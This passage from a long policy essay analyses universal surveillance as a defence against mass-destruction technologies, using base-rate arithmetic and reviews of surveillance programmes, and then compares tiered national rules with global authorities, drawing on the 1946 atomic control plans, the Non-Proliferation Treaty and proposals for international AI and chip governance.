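Money is probably not the main obstacle. At the earlier value of $9 million per death prevented, $1.12 trillion is worth spending if it prevents about 124,000 expected deaths a year. Lowering the yearly chance of an event that kills 1.2 billion people by about 1 in 10,000 would do that. If people would on average want $1,000 a year to put up with the tag, the total cost would rise to $9.1 trillion, and the required reduction would rise to about 1 in 1,200.

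### What a very good detector would find

Suppose, as before, that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, intends mass destruction. Suppose also that a detector catches 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 7,992 plotters and miss eight, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter.

The base rate fallacy is judging such a detector without considering how rare its target is. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of air passenger screening, argues that EU judges and lawmakers struggle to account for this fallacy. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) points out that a search for rare but very dangerous people has to flag many people to avoid missing them. But a list of more than 200,000 terrorism suspects is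 useless because nearly all of them are innocent, and the detector's list would be forty times as long.

Bostrom expects that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent.

The true ratio could be much worse, because cameras record actions rather than intentions. If only 80 of the 8,000 began preparing an attack in a given year, the detector would flag 100,000 innocent people for each of those 80.

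According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), the more attributes a system monitors, the more innocent people match a suspicious pattern by chance. If a system looks for 100 patterns and an innocent person has a 1-in-100,000 chance of matching each one, about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people will match at least one. With 1,000 patterns, about 80 million will.

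### What repeated checks would change

A second look removes most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of those in the first. Here each check is as accurate as the original detector, and the authorities act only on people who fail every check:

| Checks | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,992 | 8 | 8 million |
| 2 | 7,984 | 16 | 8,000 |
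| 3 | 7,976 | 24 | 8 |

In practice, successive checks tend to make the same mistakes. A farmer mixing fertilizer may worry the human officer for the same reason he triggered the AI. If the second check cleared only 90 per cent of the innocent people, 800,000 of them would remain, or 100 for each plotter. Bostrom thought a terrified public would accept that ratio.

Constant monitoring also repeats the first check, so false alarms accumulate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, about 31 per cent of the world's population, or 2.4 billion people, would face at least one false alarm a year. About 250,000 officers on duty each day could still handle every alert if each took 15 minutes. False alarms on this scale rule out automatic arrest, but officers could still have a short conversation with each person flagged.

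Bostrom also suggests having the public review suspicious clips. The system would send each clip, without names, to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least 10 voted to investigate. If each citizen had an independent 5 per cent chance of voting wrongly, the panels would reduce 8 million false alarms to about 225,000. But everyone on Earth, including children, would have to review about one clip every ten days.

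Missed plotters matter more when each can do more damage. Eight people with city-destroying bombs could kill millions, far below Bostrom's threshold, but one person with a pathogen that could kill billions could exceed it. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 plotters, the detector could miss no more than about one in 76,000. The original detector would let through a hundredth as many attempts as a licensing scheme that stops nine in ten, but if new plotters kept appearing, both would only delay a catastrophe.

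### What research on mass surveillance has found

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies hoped to find terrorists by searching large databases for telltale patterns. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Similar methods work well for detecting bank fraud, but banks have well-organized records and improve their systems through constant use, while terrorists are rare and try to hide their activities. The council thought agencies should use behavioural monitoring at most to choose people for further investigation, and it found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the existing programmes.

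AI has improved enormously since 2008, and computers can now interpret video that once needed a human viewer. But there are still few real plots to train a detector on, and none for a new kind of weapon.

The best-known American programme collected records of nearly all calls made through certain telephone companies, but not what people said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism and traced its contacts up to three steps out. If everyone called 100 different people, that would bring in about a million numbers. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, reported that an independent federal board with access to classified files could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. The board found that in seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect,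 who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

A 2016 British review was more favourable. David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, led a team that examined 60 case studies and interviewed 85 intelligence officials about four "bulk" powers, which let agencies collect data mostly about people who are not suspects. According to Just Security's *The UK Snooper’s Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers*, he found a proven operational case for all of them except large-scale hacking, which the agencies had not yet tried. The UK government's *Review of bulk powers published* quotes his finding that hostages in Afghanistan would probably have died if agencies had not intercepted communications in bulk. The campaign group Liberty objected that he had shown the powers to be useful but not necessary.

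The two reviews are compatible because the American programme largely duplicated what the FBI could already learn, while the British agencies had several kinds of data and used them for many purposes. Neither is a close test of the Panopticon. In a kidnapping, the agencies know that a crime is under way and have some idea whom to look for. An attacker who works alone and tells nobody leaves them much less evidence, although a camera around his neck would reveal far more than his telephone records.

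In Witten/Herdecke University's *Big data in the fight against terrorism*, Alexander Ritter and Jens Harbecke warn that surveillance can motivate people to offend, a milder version of Ćirković's worry about totalitarianism. They still think mass surveillance helps against terrorism, and they want more transparency rather than abolition. How much the effect matters depends on the share of plotters the system stops. Suppose there would be 8,000 plotters without surveillance, and surveillance doubled that number. A system that stopped half of them would still let 8,000 through, the same as having no surveillance. One that stopped 99.9 per cent would let 16 through, compared with 8 if surveillance had not added any plotters.

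### The case for watching everyone

In cases like "easy nukes", the materials are everywhere and no penalty deters the attacker. Surveillance is the only specific countermeasure on Bostrom's list that can still work in such cases, because the attacker has to do something a camera can see. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could probably protect itself against a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

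The success of universal surveillance would depend on how long the preparations for an attack take, how visible they are and how much they resemble innocent activity. A team that needs a year to build a weapon could be detected at hundreds of points. If someone can assemble a bomb in five minutes and the police need twenty to arrive, they will be too late even if detection is perfect. The easiest attacks, for which universal surveillance is most necessary, therefore leave the least time to respond.

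To recognize a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, the AI would also need a description of the forbidden arrangement. Millions of people might guess why officers had told them to put down a battery. This is Szilard's dilemma again, but far more people would know the secret.

These limits are serious, but the argument survives them. If a black ball of this kind did appear, stopping most attackers would be far better than stopping none, and no milder measure could stop most of them. The case for the Panopticon is strong in that situation, but much weaker before anyone has seen such a weapon.

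### Despotism and the standby system

Because the warning might come too late to start building the system, Bostrom considers a compromise in which governments build it in advance but hardly use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give a powerful weapon to any later government that wanted to misuse them. Bostrom accepts that building a system for such "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

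If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a despot would take control of the system, the chance of it happening within a century would be 63 per cent. Past tyrannies have fallen to revolts, coups and foreign armies. A ruler who could see every conversation would have little to fear from revolts or coups, and if the system were worldwide there might be no foreign army. The risk of permanent tyranny should therefore be weighed against the disasters that surveillance prevents. For someone who regards the two as equally bad, a system that lowers the yearly chance of devastation by 1 in 1,000 but raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 1 in 500 does more harm than good.

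One of Bostrom's two main replies is "structured transparency", in which the system runs only if several independent parties consent, and each official sees only the information she needs. If five parties each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that all five would do so would be 1 in 100,000. But the risks may not be independent, since a coup could capture all five in one night. Bostrom says it is unclear how likely such safeguards are to succeed in practice, and that even a well-run system might inspire copies that lack them.

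His other reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a reckless one begun in a panic. That is possible, since frightened governments do pass bad laws. But when a panic came, leaders would have the strongest reason to remove the careful project's safeguards, and the cameras would already be in place.

### Dissent and invention

Even a system that nobody abused could make people more timid. Bostrom worries that people who feel permanently on the record will become guarded and "blandly conventional", and that a majority could force its views on people who are now protected by anonymity. Medine similarly argued that collecting telephone records could discourage journalists' sources and whistleblowers, even though nobody was listening to the calls. His board found no deliberate misuse of the records. The violations it knew of were mostly mistakes caused by the programme's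 size and complexity, and the Panopticon would be vastly larger and more complex.

A defender can reply that Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and that software could ignore everything else, including politics. But the savings on police and prisons arise only if the tags also catch burglars and drug dealers, and a government that has agreed to this will find it easy to add illegal strikes or protests.

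Universal surveillance could discourage invention or encourage it. A system trained on ordinary behaviour would tend to flag unusual experiments. An amateur chemist with a 5 per cent chance of an alert each day would have to explain herself about 18 times a year, and might give up. But Bostrom argues that policing and global governance together would make it safe to continue research even if some possible technologies would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents them. Governments could then allow work that they now forbid for fear that someone will copy it. Professional scientists might gain more freedom than amateurs lost, provided the authorities trusted the system.

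Surveillance of citizens also does not restrain the state that runs it. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own populations, so the Panopticon could make Type-2a dangers worse. It would not protect a country whose neighbour refused to take part, so he pairs it with a world authority.

### Watching only some people

Bostrom mentions several measures narrower than universal surveillance. Governments might require only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags, or merely bar people under weak suspicion from buying the materials an attack requires. They could also track key equipment, monitor scientists in certain laboratories and make it easier for colleagues to report concerns.

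Choosing people because they seem suspicious has different results from choosing them because they could do harm. Suppose the same detector watches either a million suspects, who include half of the world's 8,000 plotters, or a million specialists, who are no more malicious than anyone else:

| People watched | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7,992 | 8 | 8 million |
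| A million suspects | 3,996 | 4,004 | About 1,000 |
| A million specialists | About 1 | About 7,999 | About 1,000 |

The suspect list has by far the best ratio, about four plotters for each innocent person, but it misses half the plotters and assumes that the police are remarkably good at guessing who is dangerous. Monitoring the specialists still produces 1,000 false alarms for each plotter, because plotters are as rare among them as among everyone else. But it produces 8,000 times fewer false alarms in total than monitoring everyone, and the plotters outside the group are harmless if the weapon requires the specialists' skills or materials. Spending $14,000 a year on each specialist, a hundred times Bostrom's figure per person, would cost $14 billion, about an eightieth of the cost of watching everyone.

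Monitoring specialists is a tiered regime if they must accept it only while they do the dangerous work. A scientist who works with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic might accept cameras in the laboratory, background checks and a record of every sample, but not a camera in her bedroom. She would know the rules beforehand and could avoid them by choosing other work. Screening orders for synthetic DNA follows the same principle, because it covers only the customer's purchase.

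A suspect list sorts people by what officials think they might do, and someone the police have wrongly listed has no obvious way to get off it. It could still be reasonable policing if a judge reviewed each name and the listing expired without new evidence. Without such limits, officials would have much more reason to add names than to remove them, since they would take the blame for an attack by someone they had left off.

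The tier for specialists works only while the dangerous skill is rare. If a new kit let any biology graduate make a pandemic virus, the tier might grow from a million people to tens of millions. If anyone could use the kit, the tier would include everyone, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. A government that wants to avoid the Panopticon therefore has a strong reason to control the kit while only a few companies know how to make it.

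## Tiered rules across borders and the case for a global authority

Keeping a dangerous kit off the market at home achieves little if a company abroad will ship it to anyone. Countries face the same weakest-link problem as AI companies whose competitors are less careful. The problem arises when harm from an accident or attack in one country can spread to all the others, as in a pandemic but usually not in a chemical leak. Some writers conclude that tiered national rules are not enough and that the most dangerous work needs a single global authority.

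### One lax country in twenty

Suppose that 20 countries each have a 1 per cent chance a year of letting a pandemic virus escape from a laboratory. Nineteen of them cut their risk, and the twentieth changes nothing:

| What the countries do | Expected escapes per year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Lax country's share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.200 | 87% | 5% |
| Nineteen cut their risk tenfold | 0.029 | 25% | 34% |
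| Nineteen cut their risk a hundredfold | 0.012 | 11% | 84% |
| Nineteen stop the work | 0.010 | 10% | 100% |
| All twenty cut their risk tenfold | 0.020 | 18% | 5% |

After the tenfold cut, about 15 per cent of the original risk remains, and the lax country causes a third of it. "Weakest link" therefore overstates the problem here, because each country's laboratories add their own risk and nineteen careful countries can remove most of the total. However much they spend, though, they cannot reduce the total below the 0.01 escapes a year that the twentieth country causes.

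The result is much worse if strict rules drive the work abroad. If half the research in the nineteen careful countries moved to the lax one, the expected number of escapes would roughly quadruple, from 0.029 to about 0.115 a year.

The lax country may also be acting in its own interest. If the 20 countries are the same size, each suffers a twentieth of the harm from a pandemic. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and prevents $10 billion of expected harm worldwide saves the country that pays for it only $500 million. The other nineteen gain $9.5 billion, so they would still gain by paying for the precaution themselves. Such aid could persuade a government that is poor or indifferent, but not one that wants a weapon.

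### How uneven oversight is

In 2021 the biosecurity scholars Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz counted 59 maximum-containment laboratories, working or planned, in 23 countries. Only about a quarter of those countries scored highly on an international index of biosafety and biosecurity. The index covers laws, agencies and training, not accidents, so a country with a low score may still have a very careful laboratory, but outsiders could not count on that. Although the US government has stopped funding the riskiest pathogen research, another government can pay for the same experiments.

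Oversight of AI is patchy too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compares the preparations of 24 countries as of August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI, and fewer than 30 per cent for recognizing one another's certificates and enforcing rules across borders.

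These averages are a poor guide to the present danger, because nearly all developers of leading models are in a handful of countries. Weak rules elsewhere add little risk unless such a developer moves there or rents data centres there. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a country whose weak rules attract developers a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

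### The plan to own the dangerous stages

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its government proposed a global authority to control atomic energy. The secretary of state had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, led the committee's board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their work became the U.S. Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

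The board first considered a treaty under which nations would promise not to build bombs and would admit inspectors. It decided unanimously that such a treaty would give no security. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, so inspectors would often have to judge a government's intentions. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They would also have to keep track of scientists, probably including students.

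The board doubted that able people would want such a job, and called their likely motivation "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". It also thought that an agency with only police duties would fall behind the science; nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they don't know. Each nation would also suspect the others of cheating, and so have a reason to cheat first.

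The board therefore sorted atomic activities by danger and proposed that an international authority own the dangerous ones:

| International authority only | Open to nations and private firms |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors using "denatured" fuel, with some supervision |
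| Research on atomic explosives | |

Denatured fuel contained added material that would make it hard to use in a bomb. The board expected the authority's reactors to generate about half of all atomic power and national reactors the rest. The authority would control the safer work lightly, through licences, rules and help with design, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The plan was thus tiered, with a world body in charge of the top tier.

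International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognize. If only the authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whereas if nations could mine it for power stations, an inspector would have to show that a particular mine was supplying a bomb. The board called a national mine under international ownership a "red light". Seizing one of the authority's plants would be an equally clear warning. A state that diverted the fuel from a denatured power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs, so other states would have time to respond.

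This was an ingenious answer to the problem of detection, and it could work for any technology with a scarce ingredient and a visible early stage. But it depended on putting each activity in the right tier. The board rightly warned that the line between safe and dangerous would need constant reconsideration. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, even though such plutonium contains a good deal of the isotopes that interfere with a bomb.

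### What Baruch added and why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Acheson and Lilienthal's version had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). He also insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had once the authority was working.

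Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, a UN commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not adopt it over Soviet opposition. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

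Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. One cause was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's proposal had the same fault in reverse, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

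Inspection was also a problem, because checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, while weaker checks might have missed a hidden bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both governments.

Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to accept these risks. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Baruch's team would not compromise substantially. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which, in November 1946, he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he may have wanted mainly to deny the Americans a political advantage. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

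The veto mattered less than Baruch supposed. As Wallace pointed out, if a nation broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, whatever the Security Council decided. But war with a great power would be dangerous under any voting rule, and a modern authority would face the same problem with any member strong enough to resist it.

This was only one negotiation, and the two powers were quickly becoming enemies. Even so, it is discouraging for supporters of a global authority. The bomb had just destroyed two cities, nobody doubted the danger, and the negotiating countries had been allies a year earlier. Future negotiators may have to act before any comparable disaster, although they will probably know more about their rivals than Truman and Stalin did.

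### The partial measures that followed

Governments built a graded system over several decades instead of giving the dangerous stages a single owner. The IAEA opened in 1957, and Belfield notes that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. Treaty members may not export nuclear material or equipment to these states without safeguards, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA's model agreement for wider inspections came in the early 1970s, and the agency now grades safeguards by the kind and quantity of material.

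The system did well at limiting the number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation. Military alliances probably also helped, since countries such as Germany and Japan had less need of a bomb while the United States promised to defend them.

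Disarmament has gone much less well. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total is far below its 1980s peak, but about 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Four of the nine states are outside the treaty.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that in 2026 the treaty's members failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a final document. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear facilities. Other governments may conclude from those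 attacks that admitting inspectors offers little protection.

Scholars also dispute how much luck has helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, but historians disagree about how close he came. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks luck played a large part, while others give more credit to fear of retaliation and to the controls on the weapons.

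The absence of nuclear war since 1949 cannot settle the argument. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one, compared with 93 per cent if the annual chance had been 0.1 per cent. Survival so far is unsurprising at either rate, but over a century the higher rate implies a 63 per cent chance of war and the lower rate only 10 per cent.

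Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this, but partial measures worked best on countries without the bomb, and states that already had it kept the stages of nuclear production that Lilienthal's board most wanted to take from them.

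### Between national rules and world government

Governments can coordinate their rules without giving up control of the technology. For example, they can let international inspectors into their facilities, as they do for the IAEA and the OPCW. Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI that would set safety standards, check whether countries and companies met them, and help spread AI's benefits. It would start by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised. Later it might monitor data centres remotely, and inspectors might examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

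Critics of the idea say that governments disagree about the danger, that software is too intangible to inspect, and that the IAEA is a failure. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, that training a leading model takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. The reply about chips and electricity is a good one for training but much weaker once a model exists, because inspectors cannot count copies of it as they count fuel rods.

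Countries could also recognize one another's licences, so that a laboratory or AI model approved in one would not need approval in the others. This would save time and spare small countries the cost of doing every test themselves. But applicants would go to the most lenient regulator, whose standard would then apply in all the participating countries. To prevent this, somebody has to check the regulators. Belfield discusses a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise their airlines.

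Trade restrictions can give countries a reason to accept such checks. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every country has since joined. Belfield would apply the idea to AI through a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed the AI agency's standards.

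Chips are a promising choke point. Belfield notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of chip owners. A country cannot rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. To check where a chip is, an inspector could send it a coded message and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply from a chip 8,000 kilometres away would take at least 53 milliseconds, too slow to make the chip appear to be in the next city.

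Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip-making and training methods that need less computation. Countries might also resent it, as many resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing the world into those who may have a technology and those who may not. He thinks the AI agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. This is the most serious weakness, because Chinese developers are close behind the leaders. Belfield answers that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

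Besides national rules, the inspectorate and the chip agreement, he proposes a fourth institution, a partnership in which the United States and its allies would work with companies to train the most advanced models in a few highly secure facilities. This resembles the 1946 plan, because governments would take joint charge of the most dangerous stage. But the owner would be one bloc of countries, and its rivals would have good reason to see it as a monopoly, as Stalin's diplomats saw Baruch's plan. China could also organize its own allies. In July 2026, according to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

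The political economist Elinor Ostrom offered a reason not to worry too much about having several institutions. She studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and water supplies, and found that polycentric systems, which have many overlapping authorities of different sizes, often do better than a single central authority. The overlapping authorities can try different rules, learn from one another and catch one another's mistakes.

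Overlapping oversight makes dangerous research less likely to go ahead. Suppose a project needs approval from a university, a national regulator and an insurer, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it if it is dangerous. Fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous projects would get past all three. But a laboratory in a country with none of these checks would escape them all, and adding authorities where oversight is already good would not change that. Writing about climate change, Ostrom acknowledged that polycentric systems let some people benefit from others' efforts and let harmful activities move elsewhere.

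### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in 2025 would go further than any of these designs. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop advances towards superintelligence until the world could proceed safely. The treaty is also tiered: it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips would have to keep them where inspectors could verify their use.

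The chip limit, which may seem extremely low, follows from the limit on training. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 chips need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster is fairly harmless today. But if training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two months.

The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify. This is probably its most difficult provision. Chips are bought in large orders from a few companies, but a better training method may begin as one person's idea. To enforce the ban, governments would need to know what AI researchers were working on, and Lilienthal's board expected that kind of inspection to cause serious resentment.

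Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is harder to control than the early atomic bomb because private companies lead its development, many industries already depend on it, and its military value has no obvious limit. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but a country with advanced AI might gain a great deal from better AI, so the temptation to cheat would persist.

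*Cold War to Code War*, a paper by ControlAI, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It calls the surrender of power in arms control "largely symbolic" and argues for agreements that make this surrender politically easier. That underrates what governments would give up. Stalin would have lost his bomb programme and its secrecy, and a government that opened its data centres today might expose military work and valuable trade secrets.

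The proposal has one clear advantage over Belfield's chip agreement because China would be a leading member rather than a target. If the two countries with the most capable developers both agreed, they could do much of the work before anyone else signed. Relying on both countries also makes the treaty harder to obtain, since either could block it.

### A world authority for the top tier alone

A global authority and a tiered regime are compatible, as the 1946 plan showed. In the example with 20 countries, suppose that nine-tenths of each country's risk comes from its most dangerous experiments. Suppose also that a world authority runs all of those experiments as safely as the nineteen careful countries would, while national regulators keep the rest. The expected number of escapes would be 0.021 a year, compared with 0.029 when the twentieth country acted independently.

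That is a modest gain for such a difficult treaty. The authority would be far more valuable if it kept work from moving to the lax country, since that movement raised the figure to 0.115 in the earlier case. A more limited body might achieve much of this by refusing to trade essential equipment with countries that ignored the standards. The stronger version seems worth the extra difficulty mainly where one escape could be catastrophic and a trade ban would not work, such as when the lax country makes the equipment itself.

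An authority can limit its control to the top tier only if it can recognize dangerous work from outside. It can do this when the work requires uranium mines or large data centres. If the technology needed only glass and a battery, the authority would have to monitor every home to enforce its monopoly, and it would become a worldwide version of Bostrom's Panopticon. International ownership therefore completes a tiered regime only where the technology already has a choke point.

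Even a narrow authority would have worrying powers. National regulators can learn from one another's mistakes, but a mistake by the only body allowed to do the work would affect every country. The authority might also enlarge its own tier by declaring more activities dangerous. Lilienthal's board was right that the boundary must move as technology changes, so a treaty has to specify who may move it.

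The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves that decision to its member states, which protects well against overreach but can be slow. The members took a long time to list Novichok agents, for example.
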